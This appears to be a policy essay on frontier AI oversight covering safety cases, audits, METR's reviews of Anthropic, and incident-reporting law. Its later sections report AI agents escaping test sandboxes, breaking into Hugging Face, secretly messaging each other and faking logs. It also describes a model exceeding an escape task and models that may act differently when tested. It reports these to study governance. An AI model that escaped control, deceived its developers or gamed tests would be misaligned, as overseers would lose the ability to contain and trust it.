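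A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company must make this argument, so a regulator does not have to prove that the system is dangerous. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator may not run an installation until the regulator accepts its safety case, so a bad result has far more force than it does under Canada's questionnaire or the EU's form.

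Safety cases can still become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had missed serious hazards because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A frontier developer that has already announced a release date could easily make the same assumption about its model.

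These methods work best when someone has already identified the danger. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) address events that nobody has imagined. They sort possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies only on history covers the first group and treats the other two as impossible.

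Their proposal has three stages. One team writes detailed stories of possible disasters, including what causes each event and what could limit the damage. Insurance underwriters, working independently of that team, estimate how likely each story is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers then combine the estimates, and the process starts again with new stories. In the simplest mathematical version, the total loss over a period of *t* years is

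X(*t*) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(*t*),

where N(*t*) is the number of disasters in that period and each Z is the loss from one of them. If a kind of disaster happens on average once in 200 years and costs $40 billion each time, the expected loss is $200 million a year. A disaster that nobody has imagined adds nothing to the estimate, however large the real danger is. Each new story corrects some of that error. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to calm exaggerated fears, because an implausible story should receive a low probability once someone has to spell out every step.

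The proposed precedent is terrorism insurance. In 2024, the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind from the southwest. The exercise shows that insurers can estimate losses from an event that has never happened. But they did not have to estimate how likely the attack was, and they could look up which buildings they insured nearby. For an AI disaster, underwriters would have to estimate the probability as well, with much less information.

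### What an ordinary assessment could borrow

The simplest improvement to Canada's questionnaire would be to reverse its rule about unknown answers. A department that doesn't know whether a system could cause severe harm would then have to find out or accept a higher impact level. Several frontier developers took a similar approach in 2025, when they added safeguards after tests for biological weapons risks were inconclusive.

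A second change would keep the worst credible outcome out of the total score. An assessor would describe that outcome, give the evidence for it and say who has the authority to accept the risk. The 1986 environmental rule offers suitable wording, but it had no duty to obtain approval, so this change would add one.

Assessors could also trace the path from a danger to a disaster. Chin divides a risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capability, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Writing down the steps between these shows where someone could intervene, for instance by restricting access to the model or to laboratory materials. This is useful even if assessors disagree about the probability, because a safeguard that blocks several paths is worthwhile under most estimates.

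AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommended that the government add mandatory safety cases and scenario planning to the Directive. This would mainly improve how federal departments use AI. To address dangers at frontier developers, a law would have to require those developers to do these assessments before testing begins, since the attack on Hugging Face started in a test.

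Developers have begun to publish documents that resemble safety cases. In October 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage the company's work or other people's. The report examined several ways such sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe and argued from the model's behaviour, its limited abilities and the company's safeguards that the risk was very low, though not zero. This argument is more informative than a score because critics can dispute each step. But readers cannot compare "very low" with the level of risk that an aviation or nuclear regulator would accept, because it is not a probability. Much of the supporting evidence also remains inside the company, so the argument's value depends partly on whether outsiders can check it.

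## Can audits made for bias and compliance find dangerous capabilities?

The calculations in a bias audit cannot show whether a frontier model could help someone attack a power grid. But ordinary compliance checks can find some of the failures that let dangerous models escape, and the rules that make bias auditors trustworthy would also suit auditors of frontier models. New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial AI products, and its experience shows how such a law can fail even when auditors have something simple to measure.

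### How New York audits hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has required employers in the city to have an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, before using certain software to screen people for jobs or promotion. Under the law and its accompanying rules, the auditor first finds each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the software moves forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the most-selected group to get the impact ratio. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.6.

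American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. In this example, chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than 1 in 100 hiring rounds, so the auditor can be fairly confident that something is wrong.

Small groups are harder to judge. In the city's own worked example, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would raise it to about 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which avoids unreliable figures but hides how the software treats the smallest groups.

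An auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the software, and must not work for, or have a significant financial interest in, a company that did. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software without breaking this particular law. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of illegal use counts as a separate violation.

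### What employers and the city did

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13.

These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers software only if it carries enough weight in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves, so two companies using the same product could disagree about whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider cannot distinguish a company that is breaking the law from one that is exempt.

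The published results were also suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold low ratios, which could help someone suing them for discrimination. Losing that case could cost far more than the city's fines.

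The city did little to correct the problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called it ineffective. The department in charge of enforcement checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

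A law on frontier models can avoid some of this by using a computing threshold, which leaves a developer less room to decide that it is exempt. But supervision would be harder. New York's officials overlooked faults in reports that consisted largely of simple division, whereas a frontier regulator would have to judge whether an auditor had tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous capability.

### When publishing an audit changed the product

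Audits can change products even when they have no legal force. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The software misclassified darker-skinned women 21 to 35 per cent of the time, but almost never misclassified lighter-skinned men.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, from 34.5 to 4.1 per cent at Face++, and from 34.7 to 17 per cent at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31 and 23 per cent. This suggests that public criticism made a difference, but there is no baseline for Amazon and Kairos, and the other three companies may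 already have been working on improvements.

These audits were effective because the researchers could use the products without special permission, other people could repeat the test on the same photographs, and the companies could see what to fix. An outsider cannot test a frontier developer's unreleased prototype. A responsible auditor also cannot publish a full demonstration that a model helps someone make a pathogen, because the demonstration would help others do the same. Frontier auditors therefore have to withhold some of their proof, and readers have to trust them more.

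### What carries over to frontier models

| Feature of the audit | Hiring software | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The auditor has no stake in the employer or vendor | Just as necessary, but few experts have no ties to developers |
| Access | Mostly data on past applicants | The model, its safeguards and internal records |
| Duty to publish | A summary of the results | Conclusions and methods, without dangerous details |
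| Auditor's liability | Local Law 144 has no special provision | Could follow financial auditing, where investors can sometimes sue the auditor |
| Fixed metric | The impact ratio | None for most dangers |
| Settled population | People who applied for the job | Anyone who might use, attack or steal the model |
| Finished product | Usually a tool already in use | A model that changes in training and gains new tools after release |

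Lawmakers can adapt the independence, access, publication and liability rules of bias audits to frontier AI, because these are features of the institution. But frontier auditors have to work without the metric, the population and the finished product that bias audits rely on, since those depend on what is being measured.

The lack of a fixed metric caused difficulty when METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 model before its release in June. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find the upper limit of its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR did not have enough harder tasks ready to find the limit. It still judged that the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.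 An impact ratio does not have this problem, because it compares applicants with each other.

Compliance auditing is more directly useful. The 2026 incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI both began in test environments that failed to keep models off the internet. An auditor can check whether a test environment is isolated, or ask what happened after the last ten security alerts, without measuring a model's hacking ability. These checks could show that a company was unprepared for a dangerous capability, though they would not detect the capability itself.

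### What ten thousand clean tests show

Suppose an auditor runs *n* independent tests and the model never misbehaves. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 300 in a million uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Auditors of hiring software rarely face this problem, because unfair selection happens often enough to show up in the data.

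The real uncertainty is usually greater than the formula gives. If the 10,000 tests are 100 variations on each of 100 scenarios, and the model responds the same way to every variation of a scenario, the auditor has only about 100 independent results, and the limit rises to about 3 per cent. The formula also assumes that real use resembles the tests, but attackers search for the few requests that cause a failure and then repeat them.

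The model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, for example by noticing that a scenario is unrealistic. Clean results would then put an upper limit only on how often the model fails when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the dangers of the company's own models, acknowledges that they may notice tests more often than the company believes.

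In a capability test, one success at a dangerous task is strong evidence that the model can do it, but a failure is only weak evidence that it can't. An auditor who wants to show that a model is safe therefore needs evidence other than its answers.

### How much the auditor can see

Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access.

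| Access | What the auditor receives | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to questions | Finding failures that the auditor can provoke |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | A more efficient search for failures |
| White-box | The weights and internal calculations, with permission to modify the model | Retraining the model to reveal abilities that its refusals hide |
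| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | Checking how the company built the model and what its tests left out |

An auditor who can only query a model may see it refuse to help with a weapon and be unable to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has only learned to refuse. The difference matters because someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals with a little more training. An auditor with white-box access can try the same training.

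Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access will expose valuable secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can analyze a model remotely without receiving a copy of its weights, or work on the company's premises, and be legally bound to confidentiality in either case. Banks have long let government examiners see confidential records under similar arrangements.

Outside-the-box access has already proved useful at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first review of its cybersecurity tests missed a group of tests that also had internet access. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and the transcripts contained a fourth break-in, which happened in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.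 An outsider who could only question the model would not have found the January break-in, because the evidence was in the company's records.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic kept the right to remove some sensitive findings from what they publish.

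### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's main published reviews examine Anthropic's own arguments about risk. One of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. It examines Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's report covered an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, so the review extended to the development stage.

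Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be able to do much harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop most of the remaining dangers. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They placed much less weight on Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A conclusion that depends on limited abilities will weaken as models become more capable, even if the safeguards stay as good as they were.

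The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, because Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before it introduced employee-like access. That version included examples Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

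A second set of reviews, published on 5 November, drew on the deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. This disagreement is more useful to a regulator than the agreement because the threshold is meant to prompt action before danger becomes severe.

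However, readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied that review, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The October reviewers had seen much less but could publish their whole review. As auditors gain access to more secrets, the public may have to take more of their conclusions on trust.

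Ordinary checking also found errors. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Anthropic's models could not automate research. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that a bias auditor with no training in AI safety could have caught. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. METR accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but found that the report did not establish it.

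### Audits without a settled standard

METR had no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk of auditing. Companies don't make standard claims about risk that an outsider can confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model that does well on a test of its behaviour may only have learned to do well on that kind of test. Cotra wants developers to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can work out what a good standard would be.

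*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the law start with broad principles for safe development, that regulators and outside experts closely watch how companies apply them, and that the rules become more specific as knowledge improves. A precise rule, such as a required test procedure, is easy to enforce, but it soon goes out of date and encourages companies to do only what it literally requires. Starting with principles gives auditors more to do than Local Law 144 does, but it also depends more on their judgment.

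*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) focuses on how thorough an audit is. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. If the level were published, readers could judge how much weight to give an approval. METR's October review, which relied on one company document, would deserve less weight than an investigation by people with access to the company's records.

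Illinois is requiring audits without waiting for a standard. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Developers will have to take part, whereas METR's work at Anthropic was voluntary.

A yearly audit may be too infrequent for a frontier model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold between annual audits. An audit of the company's security, monitoring and test procedures would stay relevant for longer than an audit of one model, though a new model might defeat safeguards that worked on the previous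 one.

Few governments are ready to supervise this work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at evaluating AI systems and verifying compliance.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

In New York, employers or their software vendors usually choose and pay the auditors who check hiring tools. An auditor who reports bad results may lose the client, and frontier developers could put the same pressure on their auditors.

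Payment is only one threat to an evaluator's independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for evaluations, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work still has a reason to avoid offending it.

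Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Anthropic's other evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm that partnered with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt its models. American rules generally bar accounting firms from auditing companies they have a direct business relationship with.

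Those rules became stricter after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. The year before, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, required a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

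The evidence that fees corrupt auditors is mixed. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined American companies in financial distress and found that auditors who earned more from non-audit services were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. One explanation is that auditors also fear lawsuits and the loss of their reputation. Auditors of frontier AI currently have less reason to fear either, because hardly anyone can tell when they have made a mistake.

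Inspection by a public body seems to improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries that kept the American inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings about failing companies and reported more weaknesses in financial controls. But inspection has not made auditing reliable. In 2023 the inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for some part of their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits examined. The inspectors choose many audits because those audits look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

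The best experimental evidence comes from a trial with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories reduced their emissions. Because the researchers made all these changes together, the trial cannot show which one mattered most.

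A company can also strengthen its own checks with an internal audit team. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends that this team report directly to the board of directors and be independent of senior managers. Studies in other industries link such teams with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. The teams could work year-round, which would help between annual outside audits, but senior managers can still gain control of them.

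A state could copy much of the Gujarat scheme for frontier developers by charging them a fee, choosing their auditors and paying the auditors from a common fund. Because so few people are qualified, random assignment might mean choosing between two or three teams. Repeating the measurements would be even harder. A second team in Gujarat could return to the same chimney, but a frontier auditor's judgment may depend on a model that has since changed, or on interviews and records that nobody else is allowed to see. Regulators would need to make auditors preserve the model version, test instructions and transcripts, and the second team would need the same access as the first.

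## Do reports of everyday failures warn of disasters?

Reports of small failures can warn of a disaster if the disaster would happen in the same way and have to get past the same safeguards. A decline in other small failures can be falsely reassuring, as BP learned after an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005. Most AI reporting schemes concentrate on harm that has already happened, so they tend to miss the harmless failures that most resemble a catastrophe.

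### Heinrich's triangle

The theory behind incident reporting is that near misses, minor accidents and disasters have common causes, so an organisation that counts and studies the small events can prevent the large ones. Its best-known source is *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) by Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. Heinrich estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

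If the triangle's proportions are fixed, managers have an easy way to reduce rare events. A factory may go years without a serious injury, but it has plenty of near misses, and halving the incidents at the bottom of the triangle would also halve those at the top.

But Heinrich was comparing different outcomes of "similar" accidents. A worker who trips over a cable, for example, may be unhurt or may break a hip. It doesn't follow that a factory with fewer trips will have fewer explosions. The ratio is also hard to trust because Heinrich's case files have not survived.

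### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their instructions allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

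The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within 10 days, the FAA will usually not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents. NASA's analysts read the reports and alert whoever can fix a hazard. They also remove names and other identifying details and put the reports in a public database, where other airlines can learn from them.

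The system works because experts study the reports, not because anyone counts them. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous or only that pilots are more willing to report.

Aviation also collects information from many people. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine hazardous industries and found that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. One study they cite estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least 10 others contribute. International rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international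 AI incident response* (2026).

### What BP's injury rates missed

The Texas City explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Afterwards the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US secretary of state James Baker, examined safety management at all five of BP's American refineries. The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns events such as falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and other conditions that can lead to a fire or explosion.

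BP had greatly reduced its rate of personal injuries. The panel found that the company mistook this improvement for evidence that its process safety was acceptable, which created "a false sense of confidence". Handrails and better shoes can prevent falls, but they won't stop a tower from overfilling with fuel. The panel also warned that a long period without a major accident does not prove that a refinery is safe.

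These findings count against relying on injury rates, but small events may still be useful warnings. In the years before the 2005 explosion, flammable material escaped eight times from the vent stack that later released the fuel, and BP did not properly investigate. The panel reported that BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five refineries, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, called on BP's executives to improve incident reporting and adopt new measures of safety performance.

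### When a small event is informative

Suppose a company records several kinds of event. For each kind, let *n* be the number of events a year and *q* the chance that one of them gets past all the remaining safeguards and becomes a disaster. The expected number of disasters a year is

*n*₁*q*₁ + *n*₂*q*₂ + …

At a hypothetical refinery, workers fall 100 times a year and overfill a vessel 4 times a year. None of the falls could cause an explosion, but each overfill has a 1 in 200 chance of causing one, so explosions would happen about once every 50 years on average. If managers halve the number of falls, total events drop from 104 to 54, but the risk of an explosion stays the same. Heinrich's reasoning works for the overfills because they share a mechanism and safeguards with the explosion.

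The value of *q* also determines how much warning to expect. If 1 event in 100 becomes a disaster, there will be 99 near misses on average before the first disaster, and a 1 per cent chance of no warning. If 1 event in 2 becomes a disaster, the chance of no warning is 50 per cent. A test environment with several layers of protection may resemble the first case. A model that gives an attacker workable instructions for a pathogen may be closer to the second, because the developer has few ways to intervene once the attacker has the instructions.

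### Which AI incidents resemble a catastrophe

By this standard, the most harmful AI incidents are not always the most informative. A hiring tool that rejects women has usually learned a pattern from past decisions, and its failure provides almost no evidence about whether an agent could escape from a test. Wei and Heim mention a scam in which criminals used AI to steal $25.6 million. The scam exploited people's trust, and such frauds could become rarer without a dangerous model becoming any easier to contain.

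Wei and Heim also mention attackers who used AI to help plan bombings. These cases are closer to a biological catastrophe, because in both a person has to get useful help from a model despite its refusals and the developer's monitoring. They can reveal weaknesses in those safeguards, but not how hard it would be to obtain a pathogen or work with it in a laboratory. A suicide after conversations with a chatbot may also be informative if the company's software flagged the conversations and nobody acted, because the same failure could let a more dangerous user continue.

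The failure that most resembles a loss of control is an agent escaping a test without harming anyone. OpenAI had a warning of this kind when an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had another in January, a break-in that its staff overlooked until August. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an even earlier kind of warning. A researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from an isolated system and send a message. Mythos did so, then went beyond the task by building a route to the wider internet.

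At Texas City, BP became better at preventing ordinary injuries while neglecting the risk of explosions. A company can be careful about only the harms it measures. This weakens the argument that, since AI accidents mostly come from careless companies, any failure is a warning, whatever its mechanism. Several unrelated failures at one developer are still a good reason to look more closely, but a decline in them is poor evidence that catastrophic risk has fallen.

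### What existing schemes collect

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of alleged harms and near harms involving AI. Anyone can submit a case, and editors check submissions before publishing them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches news reports for incidents. Its definition of an incident covers actual harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework to help countries and industries collect comparable information.

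These collections are useful for finding patterns in public harms, but journalists rarely learn about failures that stay inside the developer's company. Wei and Heim note that independent databases often lack the technical details needed to learn from an incident, and that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society groups rather than industry. Eight of the nine industries they studied also have other reporting systems.

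Developers' own monitoring also misses incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. The paper found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses in AI. The World Internet Conference report on 24 countries found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

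Governments can require information that databases cannot obtain, but most of the legal definitions begin with harm. The table includes New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

| Scheme | What counts as an incident | Near misses? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
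| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Yes | None; voluntary |
| OECD monitor and framework | Actual harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | No | None; voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | No | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases |
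| AI Act, Article 55: models with systemic risk | The same "serious incidents"; the Code of Practice also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | No | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require harm | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
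| New York, RAISE Act | The same definition as SB 53 | As in SB 53 | 72 hours |

New York will require reports much sooner than California does, but it uses California's narrow definition, so it could miss the same events.

### Why California's rule did not cover the attack

Under SB 53, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told lawmakers on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reports. The office later explained that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The statutory text, which AGORA reproduces, gives four definitions of a critical safety incident:

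- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents took data and credentials from Hugging Face, but nobody appears to have been hurt.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The attack was a cyberattack by a model that had escaped control, which fits part of the law's definition of catastrophic risk, but the known damage was far below the law's thresholds.
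- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control, but again without any known injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. No injury is necessary.

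Only the definition based on deception can seriously be argued to cover the attack. Mission Local reports that, according to an analysis by METR and Redwood Research, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, which is narrower than KQED's July report that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was designed to measure how well models could hack, so the exclusion arguably doesn't cover the agents' deception of OpenAI.

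It is harder to say whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. A sceptic could argue that the agents were trying to cheat on a test and did limited damage, while someone who favours reporting could reply that agents able to break into another company and falsify records might do much worse with a different goal. Snow gave the state's view 16 days before the METR and Redwood analysis, the best evidence of deception, became public. The law leaves the first judgment to the developer, which has an interest in finding that the risk did not increase.

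Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* criticises the law for not requiring developers to report the specifics of a risk until harm has occurred. The deception definition is a narrow exception. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but a developer could complete one without listing every escape.

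Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where the public can also report incidents. Hugging Face could have used the portal, but when it disclosed the attack, it did not know that an AI developer's test was responsible. Victims can report what happened on their own systems, but only the developer could have reported the earlier escapes.

Those earlier escapes are the strongest case for a near-miss rule. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence of its role in the attack, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. If the law had required a report when staff first saw agents reaching the internet, in late May, it would have been due in mid-June, about a month before the attack peaked. Officials could then have asked why the tests were continuing, and other developers could have checked their own, though a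 report would not have stopped the tests by itself.

### What European officials knew and asked

EU officials could have learned of the attack and OpenAI's responsibility for it from the two companies' public statements in July. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that account does not mention the EU's AI Office.

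The Act's definition of a serious incident does not clearly cover the attack. OpenAI's agents broke into production servers, but that was probably not a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and it is debatable whether the cost of the break-in counted as serious harm to property. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, more clearly calls for a report because it sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Counting from 20 July, a report would have been due on 25 July. But it is unclear whether these duties cover the unreleased prototype that led the attack.

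In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. Uuk adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Because the Commission was still asking for the number of incidents four months after the attack, it probably had not received complete reports as they happened.

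### Proposed changes to SB 53

The monitoring duty that OpenAI requested in August would apply only to potentially serious incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face.

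The definition would leave out other informative failures. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own cloud systems on 19 July without needing to compromise anyone else's information. The definition also might not cover a model that disabled its monitoring but stayed inside the test environment. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes OpenAI's proposal mainly as a duty to monitor, rather than a duty to report. Unless the reporting rule changed to match, a developer could detect a near miss and still keep it from the state.

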